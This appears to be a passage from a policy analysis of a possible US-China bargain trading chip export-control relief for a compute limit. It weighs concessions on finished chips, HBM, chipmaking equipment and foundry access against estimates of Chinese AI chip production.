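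The H200 decision is evidence against early concessions, since Trump seemed to get nothing from China in return, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. But it was a poor test of the critics' view, because Washington sold the chips for a fee and gave Beijing little reason to see the sale as a gesture of trust.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes combining firm export controls with preparation for a deal. In a 2026 report responding to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, IFP recommends stronger controls on chipmaking equipment and chip controls with fewer gaps, to give the United States "more time and leverage". It also recommends building a fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration, developing ways to monitor computing power abroad without the other country's help, and having American officials use the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification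 measures. This preparation would address a weakness in waiting for a treaty, because leverage is of little use if nobody can verify the limits it secures.

### Tightening first

McGuire would tighten the controls now and leave them out of the talks. Writing before the May 2026 summit, he put the American lead at eight months and described three ways to change China's attitude to an agreement on AI safety. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that China behaved well. It could wait for a disaster that frightened both countries, as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union before they agreed to a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in the controls, which he thinks could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months.

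Under his plan, the US would offer no relief and wouldn't tell Beijing how to avoid the pressure, so R and T are both close to zero and the plan depends on S. He expects that a China that was falling far behind and feared American AI would value even "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities." He also expects it would comply, for fear that superior American models could detect cheating and help punish it. Pressure might also lower L, since a country with little hope of catching up gives up less when it stops trying.

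McGuire has evidence that the controls matter. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. ChinaTalk's interview on lithography describes a similar gap in total stock, with around a million H100 equivalents in China and more than 30 million in the United States. Chinese companies rent almost another million abroad. The interviewers acknowledge that these are rough estimates.

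A longer American lead might make China willing to sign, but it could also make the United States lose interest. A limit on a competitor two years behind is worth less to Washington than a limit on one eight months behind, and American companies would have more to lose by slowing down.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, thinks the pressure is dangerous. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, he warns that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. Either government might also contemplate attacking the other's data centres. Both would then have to weigh the risk of war when deciding whether to sign an agreement. That risk would make an agreement more valuable to both countries, but it would also make the pressure much more dangerous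 to apply.

Triolo also argued that US policy had blocked progress towards international safety rules and would continue to block it. China joined an AI dialogue in 2026 without any relief on chips, which counts against a broad reading of his claim. But the dialogue has not yet produced the kind of rules he had in mind, so he could still be right about the rules themselves.

### Sullivan's case against negotiating

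Jake Sullivan refuses to bargain over the controls because of how much he thinks advanced AI will matter. He told The Wire China that it would bring strategic, military and intelligence advantages that America "should never surrender" to a competitor. Every advanced chip sold to China works against the goal he set in September 2022, weeks before the first controls. He said then that a lead of a couple of generations in technologies such as semiconductors was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

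A compute limit could in principle also protect the US lead, if it kept China's computing power below that of the United States. But Washington would permanently give up chips in exchange for a promise that Beijing could withdraw, which is a good reason to demand very reliable monitoring or refuse the deal.

Bargaining can also damage the controls before anyone signs a deal. A former official from the first Trump and Biden administrations told The Wire China in 2025 that the administration would do little on export controls until the president had most of what he wanted on trade. Tens of thousands of licence applications had stalled, and specialist staff were leaving the Commerce Department. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes a broader shift in which deal-making is displacing earlier administrations' policy on technology competition. If China finds that withholding minerals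 gets it chips, as it may have with the H20, it also has a reason to withhold minerals again.

Sullivan told The New York Times that Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was "nuts". The sale looked worse because China conceded nothing in return, but by Sullivan's reasoning, a concession would not have made it acceptable.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* replies that Washington must weigh the advantage it wants to preserve against the damage to other interests, such as American companies' position in world markets. As its title indicates, the argument for loosening depends on how fast AI is advancing. McGuire says the capabilities of leading models double every four months, and at that pace the argument looks weaker than it did when Trump announced the sales.

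Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations disagrees with Sullivan about whether the controls work. According to an interview with him in The Wire China, he argued in The New York Times that they had failed and that the United States and China should strike an agreement on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast with McGuire, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could eventually be a model.

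Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. But chips would be harder to use this way if, as Mallaby assumes, the controls have failed. China would then not give up much to have them lifted, and an agreement would have to depend on American restraint or a danger that both governments feared.

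### Keeping chips out of the AI talks

Others object to putting chips and safety in the same negotiation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the official dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts about matters such as testing models before release. Neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government favoured that policy for its own reasons, so neither had to make a concession to get the other's agreement.

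MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington against even contemplating giving China more powerful chips in exchange for restricting its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They also don't want the talks used to limit the capabilities of Chinese models. Their reasoning is strongest for precautions that a country would want to take anyway. For example, a developer that tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons protects its own country, whatever its rivals do. But a country that alone limits its total computing power may fall behind, so some form of exchange is hard to avoid there. MacCarthy and Schonander do leave room for separate talks on export controls.

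Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls a grand bargain on AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He also rejects "chips for safety", the easing of chip controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Such commitments would be vague and hard to check, so the United States could deliver chips and get very little. A compute limit would at least give inspectors something to count. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, adds that a package deal would make safety work vulnerable to any trade dispute. For example, if talks about catastrophic risks depended on chip deliveries, a dispute over soybeans could interrupt both.

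The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for a more ambitious September dialogue and urged the two governments to explore slowing frontier AI development together. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave subjects such as red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides had built some trust.

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy, wants to tighten the controls while cooperating with China on a few risks that cross borders. He writes in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) that the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing "because there was no leverage". But China demanded looser controls at those talks, which shows that Washington had something to trade and chose not to trade it. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure on a mismatch, since the United States sent technical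 experts and China sent diplomats, but the mismatch may itself show that Beijing had come to discuss the controls.

### What Beijing has asked for

When Beall met Communist Party advisers, AI laboratory directors and security strategists in China in 2026, they raised export controls first, then restrictions on remote computing and the blacklisting of companies. They proposed shifting the conversation from competition to managing risk only afterwards. Beijing still wanted looser controls before the September summit, according to *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a Tech Trenches blog post that draws on Nikkei and Reuters reports. Neither account mentions a Chinese offer to limit computing power in return.

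Chinese distrust of such limits extends beyond the terms of a deal to arms control itself. McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia before he worked on AI, writes that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When Beall mentioned in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken a decade to build nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

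The Korea Times column reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. An explicit American threat would seem to confirm this. It could make accepting any limit politically harder for Xi, and so raise L by part of the amount it was supposed to raise T. A limit that also bound the United States would be easier for him to defend at home.

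## What relief on chips, memory, equipment and foundries would each be worth

The United States can offer at least four kinds of relief, which the bargaining sum represented as a single quantity, R. A finished chip adds a known amount of compute soon after it arrives. A chipmaking machine adds no compute at first, but then adds chips every year for as long as its owner can keep it running. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and foundry access fall somewhere between the two, and their value depends on what else China is short of.

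Suppose, using invented figures, that Washington lets China buy either 100,000 H200s this year or machines that allow a Chinese factory to make 40,000 similar chips a year from the third year on. At the end of year two, China has 100,000 chips under the first deal and none under the second. By the end of year five, the factory has made 120,000 chips and is still producing more, while the imported H200s are aging. If inspectors found a violation in year two, Washington could take back neither the H200s nor the machines, but the machines would not yet have produced any chips, and Washington could still make them harder to run.

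### Finished chips

The value of a chip sale depends mostly on its size, because developers need a large stock of chips for research and for serving customers as well as for training. The Carnegie Endowment argues that whether the United States sells a few hundred thousand H200s or several million matters more than whether it sells any.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates how much computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unrestricted H200 exports, it would gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

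The ranges are wide partly because of number formats. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while the H200 needs at least 8 bits. If American developers stay with 8-bit numbers, the exports would cut their advantage from 21 times to between 4.0 and 1.3 times, or 1.2 in the study's summary. If they make full use of 4-bit numbers, it would fall from 49 times to between 6.7 and 2.1. In late 2025 the institute knew of no leading developer that trained large models at full 4-bit speed. In the mildest 8-bit case, China would gain about five times as much new compute as it would without the exports (21 ÷ 4), assuming American supply did not change.

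These results depend on assumptions about money and supply. The institute took China's chip budget from its earlier study of Blackwell exports, and estimated that the same money would buy 70% as much compute in H200s as in Blackwells, because H200 clusters are less cost-effective for training. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies and some continued smuggling of Blackwells. In some of its nine scenarios, chip factories cannot expand, so making H200s for China leaves fewer Blackwells for American buyers. The institute estimates China's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of the American total, which is close to McGuire's estimate. This figure assumes that the United States and its allies keep and strengthen the equipment controls, so it would also become unreliable under a deal that loosened them.

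The January 2026 rule caps sales of each chip to China, including Nvidia's H200, at half of what American customers have received. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025. If 85% went to American customers, the cap would be 850,000. A comparable AMD chip brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 that CNAS expects Chinese factories to make in 2026. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the cap at up to a million chips and four times Chinese output. The two estimates of the cap are fairly close, so most of the difference between the ratios comes from different estimates of Chinese output.

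Far fewer have arrived. In July 2026, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each. Together, that is about 5% of CNAS's estimate of Chinese production. China's National Development and Reform Commission must approve every purchase, and companies must keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

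Even a small delivery of Nvidia's H200 chips may help with training, where Chinese processors do worst. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, as well as more reliable software and faster links to neighbouring chips. Huawei's newer networking system reaches less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei hardware and went back to Nvidia chips, Tom's Hardware reports. A cluster of 10,000 H200s could train a model of roughly the GPT-4 generation, though leading American developers now use more than 100,000 chips at a time.

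Chips lose value with age, but more slowly for inference than for training. Developers have used each recent generation to train leading models for about four years, and the Institute for Progress expects that period to shrink as Nvidia releases new designs faster. Inference, or running finished models, is less demanding, and Nvidia said in February 2026 that cloud companies had rented out all their capacity even on much of its six-year-old hardware.

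A fixed quantity also shrinks in relative terms. If American compute kept tripling every year, as CNAS says it has historically, a shipment equal to a tenth of the US total would be about a ninetieth of it two years later. This makes a stated total much safer for a negotiated deal than a rule that lets China buy chips a set time behind the newest. The administration was reportedly considering a lag of about 18 months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Under such a rule, the permitted chip would improve whenever Nvidia's best one did, so Washington would keep conceding more without asking for more in return.

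What the United States would lose depends on whether the chips come from existing stock or new production. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 and made another 250,000 for China in early 2026. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that selling existing stock would deprive American customers. New production could deprive them, because the H200 uses the same type of memory as Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. If memory suppliers could not increase their output, every 100,000 new H200s would delay about 75,000 B200s, and the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. C would then exceed R in the earlier sum, at least if both sides valued compute equally.

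Washington could keep more control by letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad, since it could order the supplier to cut off access. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced AI models. These estimates come from a newer model than the one behind the two-fifths estimate cited earlier. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

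### HBM and China's own processors

An AI processor needs a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, as well as stacks of HBM and a packaging line to join them. The scarcest of these sets the output:

Processors made = the smallest of (dies available; HBM stacks available ÷ stacks per processor; packaging capacity)

Suppose China has dies and packaging for 600,000 processors but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 300,000. Enough HBM for another 100,000 would raise its output by a third without any new equipment. Once it had HBM for all 600,000, more would add nothing until it could make and package more dies.

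Forecasts for 2026 suggest that memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production, though the evidence is thin. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, assuming it used all the HBM it could get. Bloomberg forecast 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D. The two forecasts equal roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200 equivalents, and CNAS uses their average, 390,000. CNAS adds that production could be significantly higher if China overcame its memory shortage.

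Dies are scarce too, and the Institute for Progress bases its low estimate of Chinese output on shortages of both dies and HBM. But SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's dies, to increase its output of them by about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026. Unless Huawei's supply of HBM grew as quickly, the HBM shortage would have held back more of its chip production as the year went on.

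Huawei may have done better than SemiAnalysis expected. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that Huawei can make about 750,000 chips in 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. If the number is right, Huawei either found more memory or put less of it in each chip. Liang also reportedly asked for 200,000 Huawei processors and got 16,000, so Chinese developers would probably use any extra processors that HBM relief made possible.

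Beijing would have less reason to refuse HBM than finished chips. Imported H200s compete with the domestic processors Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy, while imported HBM would be used to make those processors.

A licence might not bring China much memory at first. The three main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold all their 2026 HBM output in advance, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand for its memory. Chinese buyers would have to wait or outbid American ones, so HBM relief could reduce the supply of American AI chips, as new H200 production also does. Two of the three companies are South Korean, so Washington would also need Seoul's cooperation.

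Each processor needs new HBM stacks, so Washington could cut China's processor output by stopping shipments. A cutoff would take effect only after China had used up any stockpile, which is a reason to deliver in small lots. Customs officers could easily count the stacks, but inspectors would need to see the packaging plants or the finished processors to know how much computing power the stacks had been used to build.

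### Chipmaking equipment

Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue of all. He urged Congress to tighten the controls, partly because the machines would make China less dependent on imports that Washington might later want to withhold.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, tries to estimate how much China's own chip production will matter. It compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent and smuggle. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. The American advantage falls from 7 times in 2027 to 5 times in 2030 if China's chip factories expand slowly, or 3 times if they expand successfully.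 In the other scenario, Washington enforces its rules strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the 2027 advantage from 6 times to 12. By 2030 the advantage is 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly.

In Rhodium's projections, the United States ends the decade with the same advantage under strict chip controls and a successful expansion of China's factories as it does under loose controls and a weak expansion. Rhodium did not model the sale of equipment in exchange for a compute limit, and the factories might expand without such sales. But based on these projections, equipment relief that sped up the expansion could, by 2030, erase about as much of the US advantage as restricting chips and rentals had added.

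Washington keeps some influence over chipmaking machines after delivery because factories constantly need spare parts, repairs and software updates. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) reports that the August 2025 licence rule for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China could therefore reduce production and eventually threaten the plants' survival. The Commerce Department planned to grant licences that would let the plants keep operating but not expand or upgrade. A deal could make a similar distinction, treating servicing for existing machines as a modest concession and new machines as a much larger one.

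The foreign-owned plants are an easy case, however, because their owners do business in the United States and have strong reasons to obey its rules. A Chinese-owned factory could stockpile parts, strip some machines to repair others, or train its own engineers. Feith points out that Dutch and Japanese companies also supply China with tools, components and servicing, so an American cutoff works poorly without their governments' cooperation. Even a complete cutoff would probably take months or years to wear a factory down, and a developer that had broken a compute limit could keep training in the meantime.

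Chipmaking machines are easy to count because they are large and few, but the computing power they add is much harder to estimate. The same lithography machine can print processors for phones or for data centres, and its usable output depends on how many of the chips work. An inspector who knew that China had bought 20 more machines would still have to find out what they were making.

### Foundry access

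Foundry access could be worth a great deal because it would let Chinese designers use better factories than China has, though the factories would stay abroad. Researchers discovered in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to get nearly three million chips from TSMC for its Ascend 910B processor. By comparison, the estimates above put Huawei's entire 2026 output at between 300,000 and 750,000 processors, although each 910C combines two of the earlier chips.

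Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 19, 2026, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Most leading AI chips use that process or a more advanced one. TSMC then told its staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence. It generally limited those designers to 28- and 40-nanometre chips without HBM or advanced packaging. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung paused shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

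BIS issued the rule on November 16, and TSMC's restrictions were public by November 20. No supplier of the other forms of relief has responded so quickly to a US order. BIS could license a single design in a stated quantity, and the foundry would know how many chips it had made. If China broke the agreement, the foundry could stop making the rest. China would keep the chips it had received, but it would not gain a factory or the skill to run one.

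The Sophgo case shows that a customer can still mislead a foundry. TSMC now checks its customers' parent companies, main shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through overseas subsidiaries. According to Holland & Knight, packaging companies also need licences when the designer lacks approved or authorised status. A negotiated allotment would therefore have to cover a chip's packaging and HBM as well as its fabrication. Otherwise, a Chinese designer could have permission to make dies but be unable to turn them into AI processors.

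Designers whose orders TSMC halted could probably resume them within months. A company that had designed its chips for SMIC would first have to adapt them to another foundry's process. Either might have to wait, since demand for TSMC's most advanced production has been about three times its capacity. Orders for 7-nanometre chips would probably interfere less with Nvidia's, which use newer processes, but they could still compete with them for packaging and memory. ChinaTalk's model of the November rule leaves out the effect on foundries because it is harder to measure, so negotiators would have a less reliable estimate of this concession's value than of the value of H200 sales.

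### Which concessions could come first

H200s from existing stock suit a small early step. Selling them would take little supply from American customers, the seller can count them, and a lot of 10,000 would do limited damage if the deal failed. A foundry order for one named design would also work, and China might find it easier to accept if it objected to buying American processors. HBM should wait until inspectors can see where the stacks go. New chipmaking equipment should come last, after China has complied with a limit for long enough that Washington is willing to accept stronger Chinese chipmaking even if the agreement later collapses. Servicing for older machines could come sooner, since Washington can refuse the next repair.

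However, China may want these concessions in roughly the reverse order. Beijing has restricted purchases of the H200 and reportedly asked for HBM, and its industrial policy gives it good reason to want equipment. Small chip sales could test whether inspections work, but they may not be enough to persuade China to admit inspectors. Chinese opinion is divided, though. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp that wants to buy the best foreign chips to keep Chinese AI from falling further behind.

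American analysts disagree even about the early steps. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip and that banning sales helped Beijing push companies towards Chinese chips. CNAS replies that these chips are still a large improvement on what China can make, and that sellers would use the sales to press for exports of more advanced chips. Feith thinks reducing the controls would subsidise China's chip industry, which would seek self-reliance anyway. Analysts disagree most about large sales. For sales of 10,000 or 20,000 chips, they disagree mostly about whether a first concession would lead to larger ones.

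Whichever concession comes first, a count of the chips Washington licenses would leave out smuggled ones. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Inspectors could use records of licensed deliveries to work out how much a deal had added, but they would still have to find the rest of China's compute.

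| Concession | Speed | Durability | Reversibility after delivery | Ease of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Fast, especially from existing stock | About four years for leading training work, longer for inference | Washington can stop later lots but not recover chips | Easy at sale; harder once chips move within China |
| HBM | Fairly fast if suppliers have any to sell | As long as the processors that contain it | Washington can stop later lots; stockpiles delay the effect | Easy for stacks; moderate for the processors made with them |
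| Chipmaking equipment | Slow | Many years, with parts and servicing | Weak and gradual, through parts and servicing | Easy for machines; hard for the compute they add |
| Foundry access | Months for existing designs, longer for new ones | As long as the chips, with no factory left in China | The foundry can halt unfinished orders; China keeps finished chips | Easy at the foundry if it knows the real customer |

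## How Chinese chipmaking changes the value of the offer

Any of these concessions is worth less to China once it can make the same thing at home. Chip controls barely came up when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed this partly to China's growing self-sufficiency, which makes relief less urgent. If that is right, R in the bargaining sum is already falling, and Washington should trade the controls soon because it can expect to get less for them each year. The figures on Chinese production only partly support this.

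### What China can make

Huawei, which designs most of China's AI processors, expects to ship about 1.5 million in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by a Taiwanese news site in 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026). Epoch AI (2026) reaches the same number by estimating how much memory Huawei can get for each of its chips. Counting chips makes Huawei look much closer to Nvidia than it is, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show:

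| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Speed of a leading chip on 4-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Total computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power in total. The number of chips Huawei makes has also grown more than their total computing power. The new Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's totals imply that the older Ascend 910C does about 80% as much as an H100. Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies, probably because SMIC loses fewer small dies to defects.

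The 1.5 million chips also include many that Huawei may be unable to make again. About 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or obtained through smugglers. They account for roughly two-fifths of its computing power in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower, more plentiful memory and are best suited to one stage of inference.

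Chinese HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of the chips, and even that estimate may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of this type of memory chip, was reportedly still doing early production runs of a recent version. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not disclose who makes it.

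Analysts disagree about whether high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main obstacle to Chinese AI chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies a month. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that the shortage comes from advanced chip manufacturing, which will be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips through 2028. HBM is the concession that would help China most if SemiAnalysis is right, but China would gain more from chipmaking equipment or access to foreign foundries if Liang is right.

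Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese designers also make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic computing power, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. These companies compete with Huawei for Chinese memory, so if Cambricon expands, Huawei may have to make fewer chips.

### A large share of a market with too few chips

The Taipei research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%, The Korea Times reports. But market share counts only the servers that companies managed to buy. Suppose Chinese companies want 200,000 servers and can get 80,000 domestic and 20,000 foreign ones. Domestic suppliers would have 80% of the market, but half the demand would go unmet. If Beijing blocked the foreign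 servers, the domestic share would rise to 100% and the shortage would get worse.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Eighteen months earlier, Nvidia had supplied the vast majority of the chips that Chinese cloud companies used for AI. Restrictions by the US and Chinese governments explain much of the decline.

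TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a shortage of computing power in China, with a widening gap between demand and supply. Tom's Hardware reports that demand has pushed the price of the 950PR up by about 20% and that Huawei's target of 750,000 will probably fall short. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand.

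### How quickly a fixed offer loses value

By CNAS's estimates, the January 2026 rule permits sales of about 890,000 H200 equivalents, a little over twice the 390,000 that China was expected to make that year. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that China makes 400,000 H200 equivalents in the first year and doubles its output every year after that, while Washington licenses 800,000 H200s a year. The effect of relief on China's new supply is:

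multiplier = (domestic output + relief) ÷ domestic output

| Year | Domestic output | Relief | Multiplier | Share of new supply lost if deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,600,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 | 33% |

China receives the same number of chips each year, but they make up a shrinking share of its new supply. The last column is especially important for a compute limit, because the threat to stop deliveries would deter China from breaking it. By the third year, China would lose a third of its new supply if it broke the limit, compared with two-thirds in the first.

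Washington could prevent this decline by offering better chips each year. If the 800,000 licensed chips doubled in power annually, relief would triple China's new supply in all three years. If they improved by 50% a year, the multiplier would fall slowly, from 3 to 2.5 and then to about 2.1. But with annual doubling, the third year's shipment would equal 3.2 million H200s, so Washington would be supplying four times as much computing power as in the first year to keep the same leverage over China.

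The example simplifies current policy. The cap of 890,000 is a running total based on past sales to American customers, who have mostly moved on to newer chips. China could use it up only once, and CNAS expects it to grow very little, so a deal that offered the same quantity every year would be considerably more generous than the January rule.

The starting ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei alone is more than twice CNAS's figure for the whole country. CNAS used forecasts for Huawei's older 910 series, whereas Epoch AI also counts hundreds of thousands of 950PRs, which do not need HBM. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so on Epoch AI's figures, relief equal to the full cap would double Huawei's new supply in 2026. If Huawei's output then doubled every year, the multiplier would fall to 1.5 in 2027 and 1.25 in 2028.

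However, output may not double. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce around 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026 with all its foreign memory. A shipment of 890,000 H200s would then still add nearly as much computing power as Huawei produced that year. The shipment would matter less if there were more smuggled memory, more chips like the 950PR or growth at Cambricon.

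By 2030 the same shipment could be worth little. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, and 890,000 H200s would add only 5% to 7% to that output. Liang expects the capacity shortage to ease considerably on roughly the same timeline, in about five years. The H200 offer may therefore keep most of its value until about 2028 and then lose it quickly.

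Even the first shipment looks less dramatic when compared with China's whole stock of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two independent estimates of that stock, one based on supply and the other on the needs of training and running Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, a figure given with confidence only to within an order of magnitude. If it is right, 890,000 H200s would increase the stock by about a third, and China could double its new supply for a year and still be far from doubling the computing power available to its developers.

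Relief from memory controls would lose value faster than relief from manufacturing controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. China would thus benefit most from HBM relief in the next two years, and relatively more from access to better factories after that.

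Until Chinese memory makers catch up, relief from HBM controls could greatly increase Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it can get from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100 equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI thinks smuggling on that scale is implausible because it would cost more than $40 billion. Licensed memory would allow the same increase if Huawei could also get enough dies and packaging.

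### The gap with Nvidia and the gap with the H200

The strongest objection to the claim that US leverage is shrinking is that Chinese chips are falling further behind. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI similarly estimates a gap of about 7 times in 2026 and 17.5 times in 2027.

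SMIC's manufacturing causes much of the gap between Huawei's AI chips and Nvidia's. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030 because the controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei can make its dies larger or put more of them in a package, but Nvidia can too. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI processors from 2030, about two years after Epoch AI expects Nvidia to do so.

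These comparisons use Nvidia's best chip, which Washington does not license for China. Huawei is closing the gap with the H200. It plans to double its AI chips' performance in each of the next two generations. From a starting point of half an H100, that would bring the Ascend 960 level with the H200's processing power in 2027 and the Ascend 970 to twice that level in 2028. Peddie reports that in September 2026 Huawei also brought forward the training version of the 960 by three calendar quarters. An offer of H200s could therefore lose its appeal even as the lead of Nvidia's best chip grows, but an offer of Blackwells would not.

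Much of the work of running a model consists of repeatedly reading it from memory, so for that work memory bandwidth may be a better measure than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 with faster memory, offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000 respectively. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It already sells a system of 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and plans one with 8,192. At that size, however, the network slows some of the traffic between distant chips.

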